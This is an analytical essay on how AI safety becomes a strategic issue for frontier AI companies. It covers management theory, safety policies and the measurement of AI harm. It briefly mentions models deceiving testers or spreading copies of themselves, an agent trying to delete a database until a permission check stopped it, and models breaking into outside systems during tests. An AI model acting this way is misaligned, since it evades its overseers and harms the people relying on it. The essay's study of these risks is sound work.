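# Why and how AI safety becomes a strategic issue for frontier AI companies

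## What it means for AI safety to be a strategic issue

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. A single general-purpose model can write prose and software, answer questions in most fields and, in recent versions, operate other computer programs for long stretches on its own. Companies train these models on large numbers of specialised chips, test them, and then sell access to them or, in some cases, publish them for anyone to download. A frontier company therefore has fairly few big decisions to make: what to train, how much computing power to use, and whether and to whom to release the result.

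AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. The harm can come from misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank's network; from malfunction, as when a model working for a customer deletes the wrong records; or from loss of human control, as when a system pursues something its operators did not want and they cannot readily stop it. Safety becomes a strategic issue when top management believes it could affect whether the company reaches its goals and changes major decisions as a result. A company may employ many safety researchers without changing its strategy.

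### From signal to diagnosis

The term "strategic issue" comes from management research of the 1970s. It arose because companies planned at fixed intervals, while important events happened in between. Ansoff (1980), in *Strategic issue management*, set out a system for spotting such events early and responding to them in "real time", with one version for strong signals and another for weak ones. A strong signal, such as a lawsuit, is definite enough for managers to work out how it will affect the firm. A weak signal is an early sign whose meaning is still unclear, such as a laboratory result suggesting that next year's model might deceive its testers, and is much easier to put off.

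*Strategic Issues* (Teixeira, Serra and Miller, 2023) reviews 77 articles on the subject and draws a working definition from them. A strategic issue is, roughly, a development inside or outside an organisation that at least some of its senior decision-makers expect to matter a great deal to its objectives. Dutton and Ashford (1993) similarly wrote that "no issue is inherently strategic", and that an issue becomes strategic when top management believes it bears on the organisation's performance.

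Teixeira and colleagues think the field has gone too far in defining strategic issues by what people in a firm notice. Developments occur whether or not anyone in the firm notices them, and whole industries have missed important ones. The objection seems right, but it does not require a new definition. If a company faces a grave danger from its own models and leaves safety off its agenda, we can still say that safety is not a strategic issue for that company, and that it should be.

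Strategic issue diagnosis is the stage between noticing a signal and making a decision. *Toward understanding strategic issue diagnosis* (Dutton, Fahey and Narayanan, 1983) argues that other scholars had neglected this stage, and describes it in terms of inputs, process and outputs. *Key Factors for Shortening Response Time in the Strategic Issues Diagnosis Process* (Potter, Minutolo and Lipinski, 2010) summarizes the model. Suppose that testers at an AI company find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. The inputs to the diagnosis are each manager's existing beliefs and interests, and the peculiarities of the issue itself. A head of sales whose targets depend on the launch would bring different interests to the diagnosis than a head of security who would have to answer for a scandal.

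Managers then redefine the issue several times as new data come in. They have to rely on past experience and judgement because the data are never complete. People from several departments take part, and each pushes for a diagnosis that suits them. The process produces assumptions, a view of what causes what, predictions, and a label. The hacking result may be labelled "a security problem", "a launch delay" or "a feature for defence customers", and different people will be in charge of it depending on the label.

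Potter and her co-authors regard this looping as inherently slow, and they surveyed firms in the Pittsburgh region to find out what speeds it up. Diagnosis was faster in firms where the group that gathered intelligence on competitors had an executive sponsor and formal roles. Because the survey covered one region and asked about competitors' moves, it is weak evidence about AI laboratories. Still, the finding fits the common-sense expectation that a safety team with an executive sponsor will get a quicker hearing than one without.

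Dutton and Duncan (1987), in *The creation of momentum for change*, identify three events in the diagnosis of a strategic issue: something triggers the diagnosis, managers judge how urgent the issue is, and they judge how feasible it is to act on it. Feasibility is easy to forget, but an executive may sincerely accept that losing control of an AI system would be a catastrophe and still do nothing because nobody has proposed a measure she believes would help.

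### Threats, opportunities and limited attention

Dutton and Jackson (1987) argued that managers label issues as threats or opportunities and that the label then guides their response. Of the 66 later papers reviewed by Teixeira and colleagues, 38 used this pair of categories. *Discerning threats and opportunities* (Jackson and Dutton, 1988) followed up with two studies. One identified the characteristics that managers associate with each label, and the other showed experimentally that those characteristics lead people to apply it. Managers were more sensitive to signs of threat than to signs of opportunity. They also used different rules to identify the two, which implies that threat and opportunity are separate dimensions and that an issue can score high on both.

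George and colleagues (2006) combined two psychological theories that, taken separately, make different predictions about how managers respond to a threat. Prospect theory holds that people facing a loss will take risks to avoid it. The threat-rigidity hypothesis holds that people under threat fall back on what they already know how to do. An AI company whose leaders see safety as a threat might therefore risk a drastic change of course, or it might tighten its existing procedures. Leaders who see safety as an opportunity, perhaps because cautious customers will pay for a model they can trust, have more reason to build products around it. Other studies link seeing an issue as an opportunity to changes in what a firm sells. Plambeck and Weber (2009, 2010) found that decision-makers who judged an issue both positive and negative were more likely to act on it, and acted more boldly. Leaders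 of AI companies may well judge safety this way.

The evidence for the "threat" and "opportunity" labels is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner noted that the belief that a label changes how much top executives take part in a decision lacked empirical support. In 1995, Smith asked managers to define, in their own words, the problems in a set of business narratives. Of the 1,376 definitions he collected, seven included "opportunity" and none included "threat". Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the research method produced many of the earlier results, since experimenters gave managers a ready-made issue and asked them to classify it. In *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks*, Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa (2008) compared the threat and opportunity scheme with judgements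 of urgency and feasibility. According to the review, urgency and feasibility better predicted both intended and actual responses. So a chief executive's choice of "threat" or "opportunity" is a poor guide to what the company will do. It is more useful to know whether managers think the problem is urgent and think they can do something about it.

Decision-makers also have to be thinking about AI safety at the right moment. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) builds on Herbert Simon's argument, made half a century earlier, that limited human attention limits rational decision-making. Decision-makers can attend to only a few issues and possible answers at a time, and only those affect what they deliberately do. What they attend to depends on the situation they are in. The firm's rules, resources and relationships shape that situation by determining who is in which meeting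 and which documents they have in front of them.

Ocasio drew his evidence for the effect of situations from field experiments by Cialdini and his collaborators on littering in parks and parking garages. People littered less after they saw a confederate of the experimenters drop litter in an otherwise clean place. Ocasio endorses the explanation that seeing this drew their attention to the norm against littering. The same point applies to executives. An executive may worry about AI risk at a conference on Tuesday and then, with her beliefs unchanged, approve a launch on Thursday in a meeting where the slides cover price, speed and a rival's release date. If results on dangerous capabilities had been a fixed agenda item at that meeting, she would have had to deal with them.

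Ocasio later defined corporate strategy as a pattern of attention, meaning what a firm spends its time and effort on and which ways of acting it has ready. *Research frontiers on the attention based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) still uses this definition. It implies that a company can make decisions about safety outside the boardroom. Simon had described major decisions that grew out of many smaller ones, without the board or any officer formally making them. At an AI company, an engineer who chooses which tests to run on a model shapes what the board can later know about it.

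### Two meanings of AI risk

Inside a company, "AI risk" can mean the harm that the company's models may do to the world, or harm to the company itself through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust. People switch between these meanings without noticing. *Blending issues and stakeholders* (Mahon, Heugens and McGowan, 2016) makes the same distinction in general terms, between what it calls social predicaments, which exist independently of any organisation, and strategic issues, which have to be issues for somebody, generally a firm.

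The harm an AI model does to the world can differ greatly from the harm it does to the company that built it. For example, criminals might use a model to help write ransomware that locks hospital computers. If no investigator can work out which model they used, the hospitals and their patients bear the whole loss, and the company keeps collecting the criminals' subscription fees. If the police do identify the model, but it gave the criminals nothing beyond what any textbook contains, the company faces a scandal and perhaps a lawsuit even though its model left the world no worse off. Managers who considered only the company's exposure would spend heavily on the scandal and nothing on the untraceable attacks.

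Food manufacturers faced a similar issue with genetically modified ingredients. *Strategic Issues Management and Organizational Outcomes* (Heugens, 2003) follows the Dutch industry's handling of them from 1992 to 2001, using interviews with 23 key figures, trade-body archives and roundtable discussions. The controversy was a strategic issue for these firms whether or not the ingredients were harmful, because consumers could refuse the products. Mahon and colleagues add that Europeans defined genetically modified organisms as a matter of public health and safety, while Americans defined them as a matter of trade. Companies therefore faced different opponents in each place, even though the plants were the same.

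How seriously a company acts on AI safety may also depend on which meaning it has in mind. Bundy and colleagues proposed in 2013 that firms respond substantively to issues that affect both their objectives and their identity, and more symbolically to issues that affect only one. If so, a company that cares about AI safety only because of legal risk will tend to respond symbolically. The proposal is theoretical but plausible.

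### Four tests of strategic status

Outsiders cannot observe what executives believe, but they can, at least in principle, check for signs that the belief has had consequences. Four such tests follow from the ideas above.

Regular attention at the top, a criterion taken directly from Ocasio, means that safety is a recurring item on the agenda of the chief executive and the board, not just a response to scandal. Money and computing power matter because Ocasio's definition of attention includes effort. Committing chips to safety is especially hard for an AI company because it could use them to train its next model or serve paying customers. To pass this test, the company must commit enough money or computing power that it has to give up something else. It passes the decision test if a safety finding has changed what it trained, or when or in what form it released a model. A company meets the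 authority test when somebody gains the power to delay or stop a model, or loses the power to push one through alone. This test rests on the structural half of Ocasio's argument, that a company that leaves every procedure and reporting line unchanged will keep attending to the same things.

| Case | Regular attention at the top | Money and computing power | Training or release decisions | Change in authority |
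|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research paper | No | Too little to count | No | No |
| Page of principles | Once | No | No | No |
| Board committee that reviews models | Yes, if it meets regularly | No | Only if its verdict has changed a decision | Yes, if it can delay or stop a model |
| Finished model withheld from sale | Yes for that decision, not proof of habit | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |

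The research paper passes none of the tests. It costs salaries and some computing time, but rarely enough for a product team to notice, and the researchers may not have persuaded anyone above them. The page of principles also fails, perhaps surprisingly, since executives usually approve it. But approving the text requires their attention only once, and practice can then continue as before. Organisation scholars call this gap between words and deeds decoupling.

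A board committee is harder to assess. Heugens describes an earlier example at Numico, a food company in his study, which set up an independent committee to test its plans on genetic modification against views in society. He classes this as co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's policy-making to avert threats to the organisation. An AI company could set up a committee for the same reason. If the committee meets regularly but can only advise, it passes only the attention test. If it can also stop a model, it passes the authority test as well. It passes the decision test only once it has changed a training run or a release, but the record of such changes may understate its influence, because managers may have stopped proposing models that they expect the committee to reject.

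Withholding a finished model from sale on safety grounds is the strongest of the four cases. The company has already paid for the training and now gives up the revenue, so it meets both the money test and the decision test. Few people below senior leadership could make that choice, so senior leaders must have considered safety at least once. But if the chief executive was free to decide either way, nobody's authority has changed, and the next decision may be different. Companies also withhold models because they cost too much to run or because a rival has just released a better one, so the motive needs checking too.

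Even a company that passed all four tests might have safety measures that do not work. In a second study, Heugens surveyed the Dutch food firms and found that actively managing the issue improved their competitiveness and their standing among their peers. These findings do not show whether the food was safer. An AI company could likewise discuss safety for an hour at every board meeting, give its safety staff a tenth of its chips and a veto over releases, and still rely on tests that miss a dangerous capability.

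## How concern about AI risk reaches a company's agenda

AI risk was on the agenda at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic from the beginning because their founders already worried about it. Founders can write their concerns into a company's first contracts and hire people who share them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were large firms with established businesses long before their executives had to say anything about dangerous AI. The concern reached them from outside, since an established firm generally needs someone to give it a reason to take up the issue.

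### Founders who already worried

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In an interview the following year, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders reportedly required it to keep the technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. These conditions did more than express worry, because they limited what Google could do. But Google never published the board's membership, and outsiders cannot tell whether the board changed any decisions. The founders also had less leverage to enforce their conditions after the sale.

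OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Earlier that year, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project with similar values and a concern for safety that came close to building such systems before OpenAI did. Stopping would be about as large a sacrifice as a frontier company could make, though OpenAI left itself to judge when the promise applied.

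Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues. He has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that people with a vision of their own should go and pursue it. The departures brought people with strong views about safety together at Anthropic and presumably left fewer of them at OpenAI.

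Warnings about AI probably helped all three companies attract donors and scarce researchers. But in 2011 or 2015 such warnings also made the speaker look slightly odd to most of the field, so they are better evidence of sincere belief than the same words would be today. More awkwardly, the founders concluded that because the technology might be catastrophic, they should be among the people building it. The belief that put safety on these companies' agendas therefore also gave them a reason to compete.

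### The issue life cycle

If a company's founders were not worried about AI risk, the usual model for how the concern reaches its agenda is the issue life cycle. In this model, a public concern spreads from a few advocates to wide attention, and then into law and routine practice. Mahon and Waddock (1992) brought several versions of the model together in *Strategic Issues Management*. *Fad and Fashion in Shareholder Activism* (Graves, Rehbein and Waddock, 2001) summarises James Post's version, in which an issue starts as a gap between what the public expects of companies and what they do. It then becomes a political controversy, then a matter for legislators, and finally something that companies fight in court or, as Mahon put it, cope with.

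Firms mostly do nothing while only a few advocates see the gap. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *DILC Phase 1*, draw on Mahon and Waddock to argue that this is because the problem does not yet touch the firm's "primary involvement arena" (roughly, its core business) or its "secondary" one (the wider effects of that business). In the late 1980s, for example, companies could safely ignore the activist Jeff Ballinger when he tried to interest people in labour conditions in Asian factories.

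Then a disaster, such as the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, or a run of newspaper exposés may draw public attention. Firms now have to respond, and they tend to start with statements. Mahon and Waddock call this symbolic action, which "involves attempts to 'frame' an issue" (quoted in *DILC Phase 2*). A firm may deny the problem, stress how uncertain its causes are, or dismiss its critics as uninformed.

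*Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)* (Penna and Geels, 2014) follows firms through the later stages. Once officials hold hearings, companies argue that voluntary measures are enough, while quietly exploring more radical solutions in their laboratories in case the rules change. When politicians introduce serious legislation, the industry fights it, but firms may stop presenting a united front. A firm that is ahead may ask for tougher rules because they would raise its competitors' costs. Full reorientation comes last, when regulation or customers change what is profitable. The American car makers had not reached this stage by 2012. They were moving slowly towards low-carbon technology, and Penna and Geels attribute their lack of full commitment to weakening pressure.

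Rivoli and Waddock (2011), in *First They Ignore You…*, argue that expectations of companies ratchet upward, so that the same conduct is first "unheard of", then "responsible", then "expected", and finally "required". Their stages come from a saying attributed to Gandhi, in which the establishment ignores you, laughs at you and fights you before you win. Nike's founder Phil Knight, for example, at first dismissed complaints about his suppliers' factories. By 2005 Nike had agreed to disclose where those factories were, and it later described disclosure as good for business.

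The ratchet is supposed to work by making a practice cheaper to adopt and harder to refuse as it spreads. Pioneers have to invent the practice and pay for it alone. As others copy it, auditors, standards and trade associations grow up around it, which lowers the cost for latecomers. Firms that still refuse begin to stand out, while the pioneers lose their distinction and come under pressure to do something harder. Rivoli and Waddock do not think this always happens. Some issues never get a trigger event, and companies sometimes resist successfully.

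### Why the subject was hard to raise

A concern also has to gain acceptance inside the firm. In *How Corporations Overcome Issue Illegitimacy and Issue Equivocality to Address Social Welfare*, Sonenshein (2016) identifies two obstacles for employees who try to turn their company towards a social issue. One is illegitimacy, which means that colleagues do not regard the topic as a proper one for the firm, so it is embarrassing to raise. The other is equivocality, which means that nobody agrees what the issue is. He sorts issues into convertible, blurry, safe and risky ones and suggests a way of talking about each. Before 2023, talk of AI catastrophe faced both obstacles, and it seems to fit the "risky" category.

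In 2015, it was embarrassing to raise concerns about AI risk. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's main deep-learning team and was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that year that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Many serious researchers agreed with him. An engineer at a large technology firm who brought up human extinction in a planning meeting would have risked her reputation for good judgement, and she would have had no accident to cite as evidence.

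The term "AI safety" was also equivocal, which was a less visible obstacle. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. A manager there might reasonably have taken "AI safety" to mean that kind of problem. Someone else might have thought of self-driving cars, or of a machine that resists being switched off. These problems call for different experts and different budgets. A manager who wanted to avoid the subject could say that another team was dealing with it.

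*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, mostly from Google and OpenAI, made the subject less embarrassing by focusing on accidents in ordinary machine-learning systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. The paper argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios. This made safety a respectable engineering topic that a machine-learning team could work on without discussing human extinction. But the term "AI safety" now covered both extinction and a broken vase, so making the topic more legitimate probably also made the term more ambiguous.

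### From one sentence to twelve policies

The trigger event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though it fits the model imperfectly because the usual examples are disasters, not popular products. It made claims about future AI easier to believe, and within months the embarrassment about raising AI risk had largely gone. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed it.

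After that, an employee could raise the subject by pointing to the chief executives who had signed. But the sentence they signed did not reduce equivocality, because it named no cause and proposed no remedy. That is presumably why so many people signed it. Meta's leaders did not sign, and a couple of weeks later Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called the fear "preposterously ridiculous". In Rivoli and Waddock's terms, Meta was still at the stage of laughing at the idea, while three of its rivals had joined the activists. Those rivals do not really fit the life cycle, in which companies are the ones who resist.

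Governments then gave companies deadlines for explaining how they handle AI risk. Before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among those that did. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm. A request for safety policies may matter more inside a company than the declaration that follows, because somebody has to write the answer and somebody senior has to approve it. People who have never thought about the subject must therefore attend to it for at least a few days.

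The companies began to write frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Most of the policies are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability set in advance at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. For example, OpenAI set one threshold at the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and has said it will not release a model that can do this until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

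At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. They also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By its latest count, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

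Rivoli and Waddock mention that even signing a voluntary code can be a trigger. Companies that joined the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary code of conduct, found that new expectations came with membership. The commitments made at the Seoul summit seem to have worked in the same way. The signatories had promised to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published that month. Latecomers also had templates that made policies easier to write, as the ratchet theory predicts. METR had indexed the existing policies, and its *Published company policies* offers example drafts and help to any laboratory that wants to write its own.

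If the origin of the concern strongly affected what a company was willing to promise, the two groups would probably have written different policies. METR's comparison allows a rough check of this.

| Company | How the concern arrived | Covers AI that automates AI research | Says when it would halt a release | Says when it would halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
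| OpenAI | Founders | Yes, as "self-improvement" | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Founders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | From outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | From outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | From outside | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies' policies make similar commitments, with small differences. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but leaves out automated AI research, the threat closest to the founders' original fear of losing control. Amazon gives conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. In under two years, Meta went from ridiculing concern about AI risk to committing in writing to stop development in certain cases. Imitation and a shared deadline would be enough to explain the similarity between policies, so a policy's text is weak evidence of how much the people running a company care about that risk.

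Outside this group, the policies vary more. Cohere's policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Companies still disagree about what a safety policy should protect people from, even though they now largely agree that they should have one.

### Where the ratchet slips

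At first sight, the record supports Rivoli and Waddock. No company had a frontier safety policy before September 2023. Less than two and a half years later, in January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 began requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. In Rivoli and Waddock's account of American child labour, the federal law came in 1938, nearly four decades after the National Consumers' League was founded in 1899.

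Public attention moved away from safety. At the Paris meeting, which its French hosts had named the AI Action Summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Officials who had warned of catastrophe in 2023 now talked mainly about investment and growth.

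A later model by Mahon and colleagues handles this better. People first name a problem, then blame somebody for it, then claim a remedy, and the issue can move backward at any point. Much depends on the name, as it did with genetically modified food. Before Ralph Nader took up car safety, American manufacturers had tried to define the problem as one of driver qualifications. Renaming AI safety "security" is a comparable change. It brings in intelligence agencies and directs attention to hackers and hostile states, which draws attention away from the possibility that the model itself is the problem.

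Attention to an issue can fall even when the problem remains. Graves and colleagues classified 2,944 resolutions on social questions that shareholders put to American companies between 1988 and 1998. Resolutions about South Africa reached 116 in 1990 and disappeared by 1996 because apartheid had ended. Resolutions about domestic poverty went from nine to eighteen to five and then also disappeared, although poverty had not ended. The decline in attention after Paris resembled the poverty case, since no one had shown that advanced AI was safe. Yet Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their policies that same month, when a promise made during a period of greater attention came due. This is perhaps the best argument for getting companies to sign commitments while people are watching.

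The issue returned in 2026, and the trigger events were closer than before to the life cycle's typical examples. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Bigelow and colleagues, in a typology that Graves and colleagues cite, call a pattern of rise, retreat and return recursive. They distinguish it from the normal curve and from issues that stop, stall or skip a stage because of a crisis.

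When AI safety returns to a company's agenda, it does not necessarily return with higher priority, and companies have loosened some of their earlier commitments. All twelve policies in METR's comparison allow for updates, which is sensible when the science is young but lets companies weaken their policies as well as strengthen them. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them since February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, has urged the company to reverse changes made in that version. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, similar to a commitment DeepMind's founders had asked for when they sold the company.

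Some companies that promised to adopt the practice have also not done so. Twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments have policies, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Three of the six without a framework are Chinese, and California's legislature and the American press have little influence over them. These exceptions limit Rivoli and Waddock's claim but don't refute it, because they say that expectations depend on place as well as time.

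Safety frameworks can become widespread and hard to abandon while their contents stay weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median, which implies a median of about 18 per cent. Rivoli and Waddock anticipate something like this, quoting the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, who held that once a practice is common enough, firms adopt it for legitimacy rather than performance.

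The most serious problem for the ratchet theory is cost. When Nike agreed to disclose its factories, it took on much the same task each year and got better at it. A frontier safety policy, by contrast, is a conditional promise that costs little while a company's models are well below the threshold. It may become very expensive when a model crosses the threshold, because the company must then build strong safeguards or hold back a product it has already paid for. The next model may be more dangerous and need more safeguards. Copying a rival's policy saves money on drafting but not on keeping the promise. So one should expect companies to revise these policies just when the policies begin to constrain them, roughly the opposite of what the ratchet theory predicts.

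Few researchers have tested the life cycle directly. Graves and colleagues mention one test, by Näsi, Näsi and Zyglidopoulos, who studied how four large forestry companies in Finland and Canada handled social issues. They compared the life cycle with legitimacy theory, on which firms act to keep society's acceptance, and with stakeholder theory, on which firms respond to the groups that can affect them. All three had some value, but they applied to different levels of analysis and different spans of time. Four companies in one industry is a small sample, but the conclusion fits the AI record. The life cycle gives a fair outline of what an industry did over a decade. To explain why Microsoft's policy has a provision for halting development and Amazon's does not, we would need to know who made those decisions and what they feared.

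## How harm from AI is measured, and which measures companies respond to

What company leaders fear depends partly on which harms they can see. People can measure harm from AI by counting recorded incidents, adding up what companies have paid in claims and settlements, looking at near misses, or estimating future harm. These methods can give very different results. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but has not yet done so, adds nothing to incident counts or legal costs, though it may account for most of the estimated future harm.

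### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is one of the main public collections of events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Its founder took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. Members of the public submit news stories, and editors decide what to add. The site asks for doubtful cases too, because its criteria are not yet settled. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the database when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. In one incident, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine. In another, a caller used AI to imitate the voice of a couple's son and asked them for legal fees.

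The editors of the database mostly have newspaper articles to work from, whereas aviation investigators can examine the wreckage. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and almost all the articles are in English. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most have submitted one. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time.

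A record made this way cannot give a rate of harm, because a rate requires a count of harmful events and a count of the occasions on which harm could have occurred. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. That standard is usable because airlines log their flight-hours. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the use of AI, and the press reports an unknown fraction of the harm. If a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, the systems may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may have used them, newspapers may have become more interested, or an editor may have had more time to add incidents.

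The count also leaves out any harm that has never happened, however likely it is. Suppose a new kind of model creates a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without the accident, and the database would show no sign of the risk in that time.

Combining databases improves coverage but solves neither problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The press was still the main source. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about the same event, and about two-thirds of the incidents came from it.

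### Claims, settlements and near misses

One advantage of measuring harm in money is that finance directors already track it. Courts and negotiators set the amounts when someone harmed by a system makes a claim. For example, Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case over Facebook's face recognition. But state law lets people claim fixed sums for misuse of their biometric data without proving any loss, so the size of the settlement reflects that law more than how much anyone suffered.

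Claims data leave out harm that gives nobody a good legal case. A chatbot that slightly misinforms ten million voters may do more damage than a faulty face match that leads to one wrongful arrest, but the person arrested is much more likely to sue. People also file claims late, sometimes years after the company has replaced the system. Insurance figures also leave out uninsured losses.

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. Suppose an AI agent working for a customer tries to delete a database, and a permission check happens to stop it. The company learns almost as much as it would have from an actual deletion, without losing the data. The AI Incident Database accepts cases of "near harm", but journalists rarely hear about a deletion that didn't happen. The developer's or customer's staff would have to find it in their own logs, and they may prefer not to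 write it down.

Even an honest count of near misses is hard to interpret, because a company that reports fifty may be more dangerous than one that reports five, or may just look harder. Researchers studying actual harm also tend to leave near misses out, as Allmendinger and colleagues did when they screened the OECD's reports. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. So near-miss counts, which would give the earliest warning, are mostly available only to the companies themselves.

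### Expert estimates of harm to come

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. Multiplying the two gives expected harm. Unlike a count of past incidents, expected harm can include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, but someone has to estimate its probability and severity.

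In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from AI might be. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, dividing their probabilities among five levels. The highest, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

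The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The average was 21.5 per cent for "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception, cyberattack and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. Assuming instead that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts lowered the average for dangerous capabilities to 12 per cent, but they put no risk below 5 per cent.

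Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The threshold for catastrophe is also lower than it sounds. American government agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the definition's other threshold, one million. An expert who gave a risk a 20 per cent chance may have been thinking of a very expensive cyberattack. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

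The ranking also deserves little weight near the top, where the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The 18 figures shouldn't be combined into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens, because the study did not ask about that and the outcomes are probably correlated. Still, a large panel of specialists thinks that catastrophe within five years is a serious possibility and that affordable measures would make it considerably less likely.

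The experts also rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to harm, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible for acting. They rated the developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. A company could therefore take these risks to itself seriously and still neglect most of the harm the experts expect.

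### Does recorded harm drive attention?

People often assume that AI companies will take safety seriously once enough has gone wrong. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. When an AI system does harm, somebody records it.
2. The record identifies a company as responsible.
3. The harm costs that company something its managers care about.
4. Managers who bear the cost pay more attention to that kind of harm and change what the company does.

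If all of this is true, companies should be most concerned about the kinds of harm that have happened most often, and their concern should rise after incidents. Researchers cannot observe managers' concern directly, so they mostly study what companies say in public.

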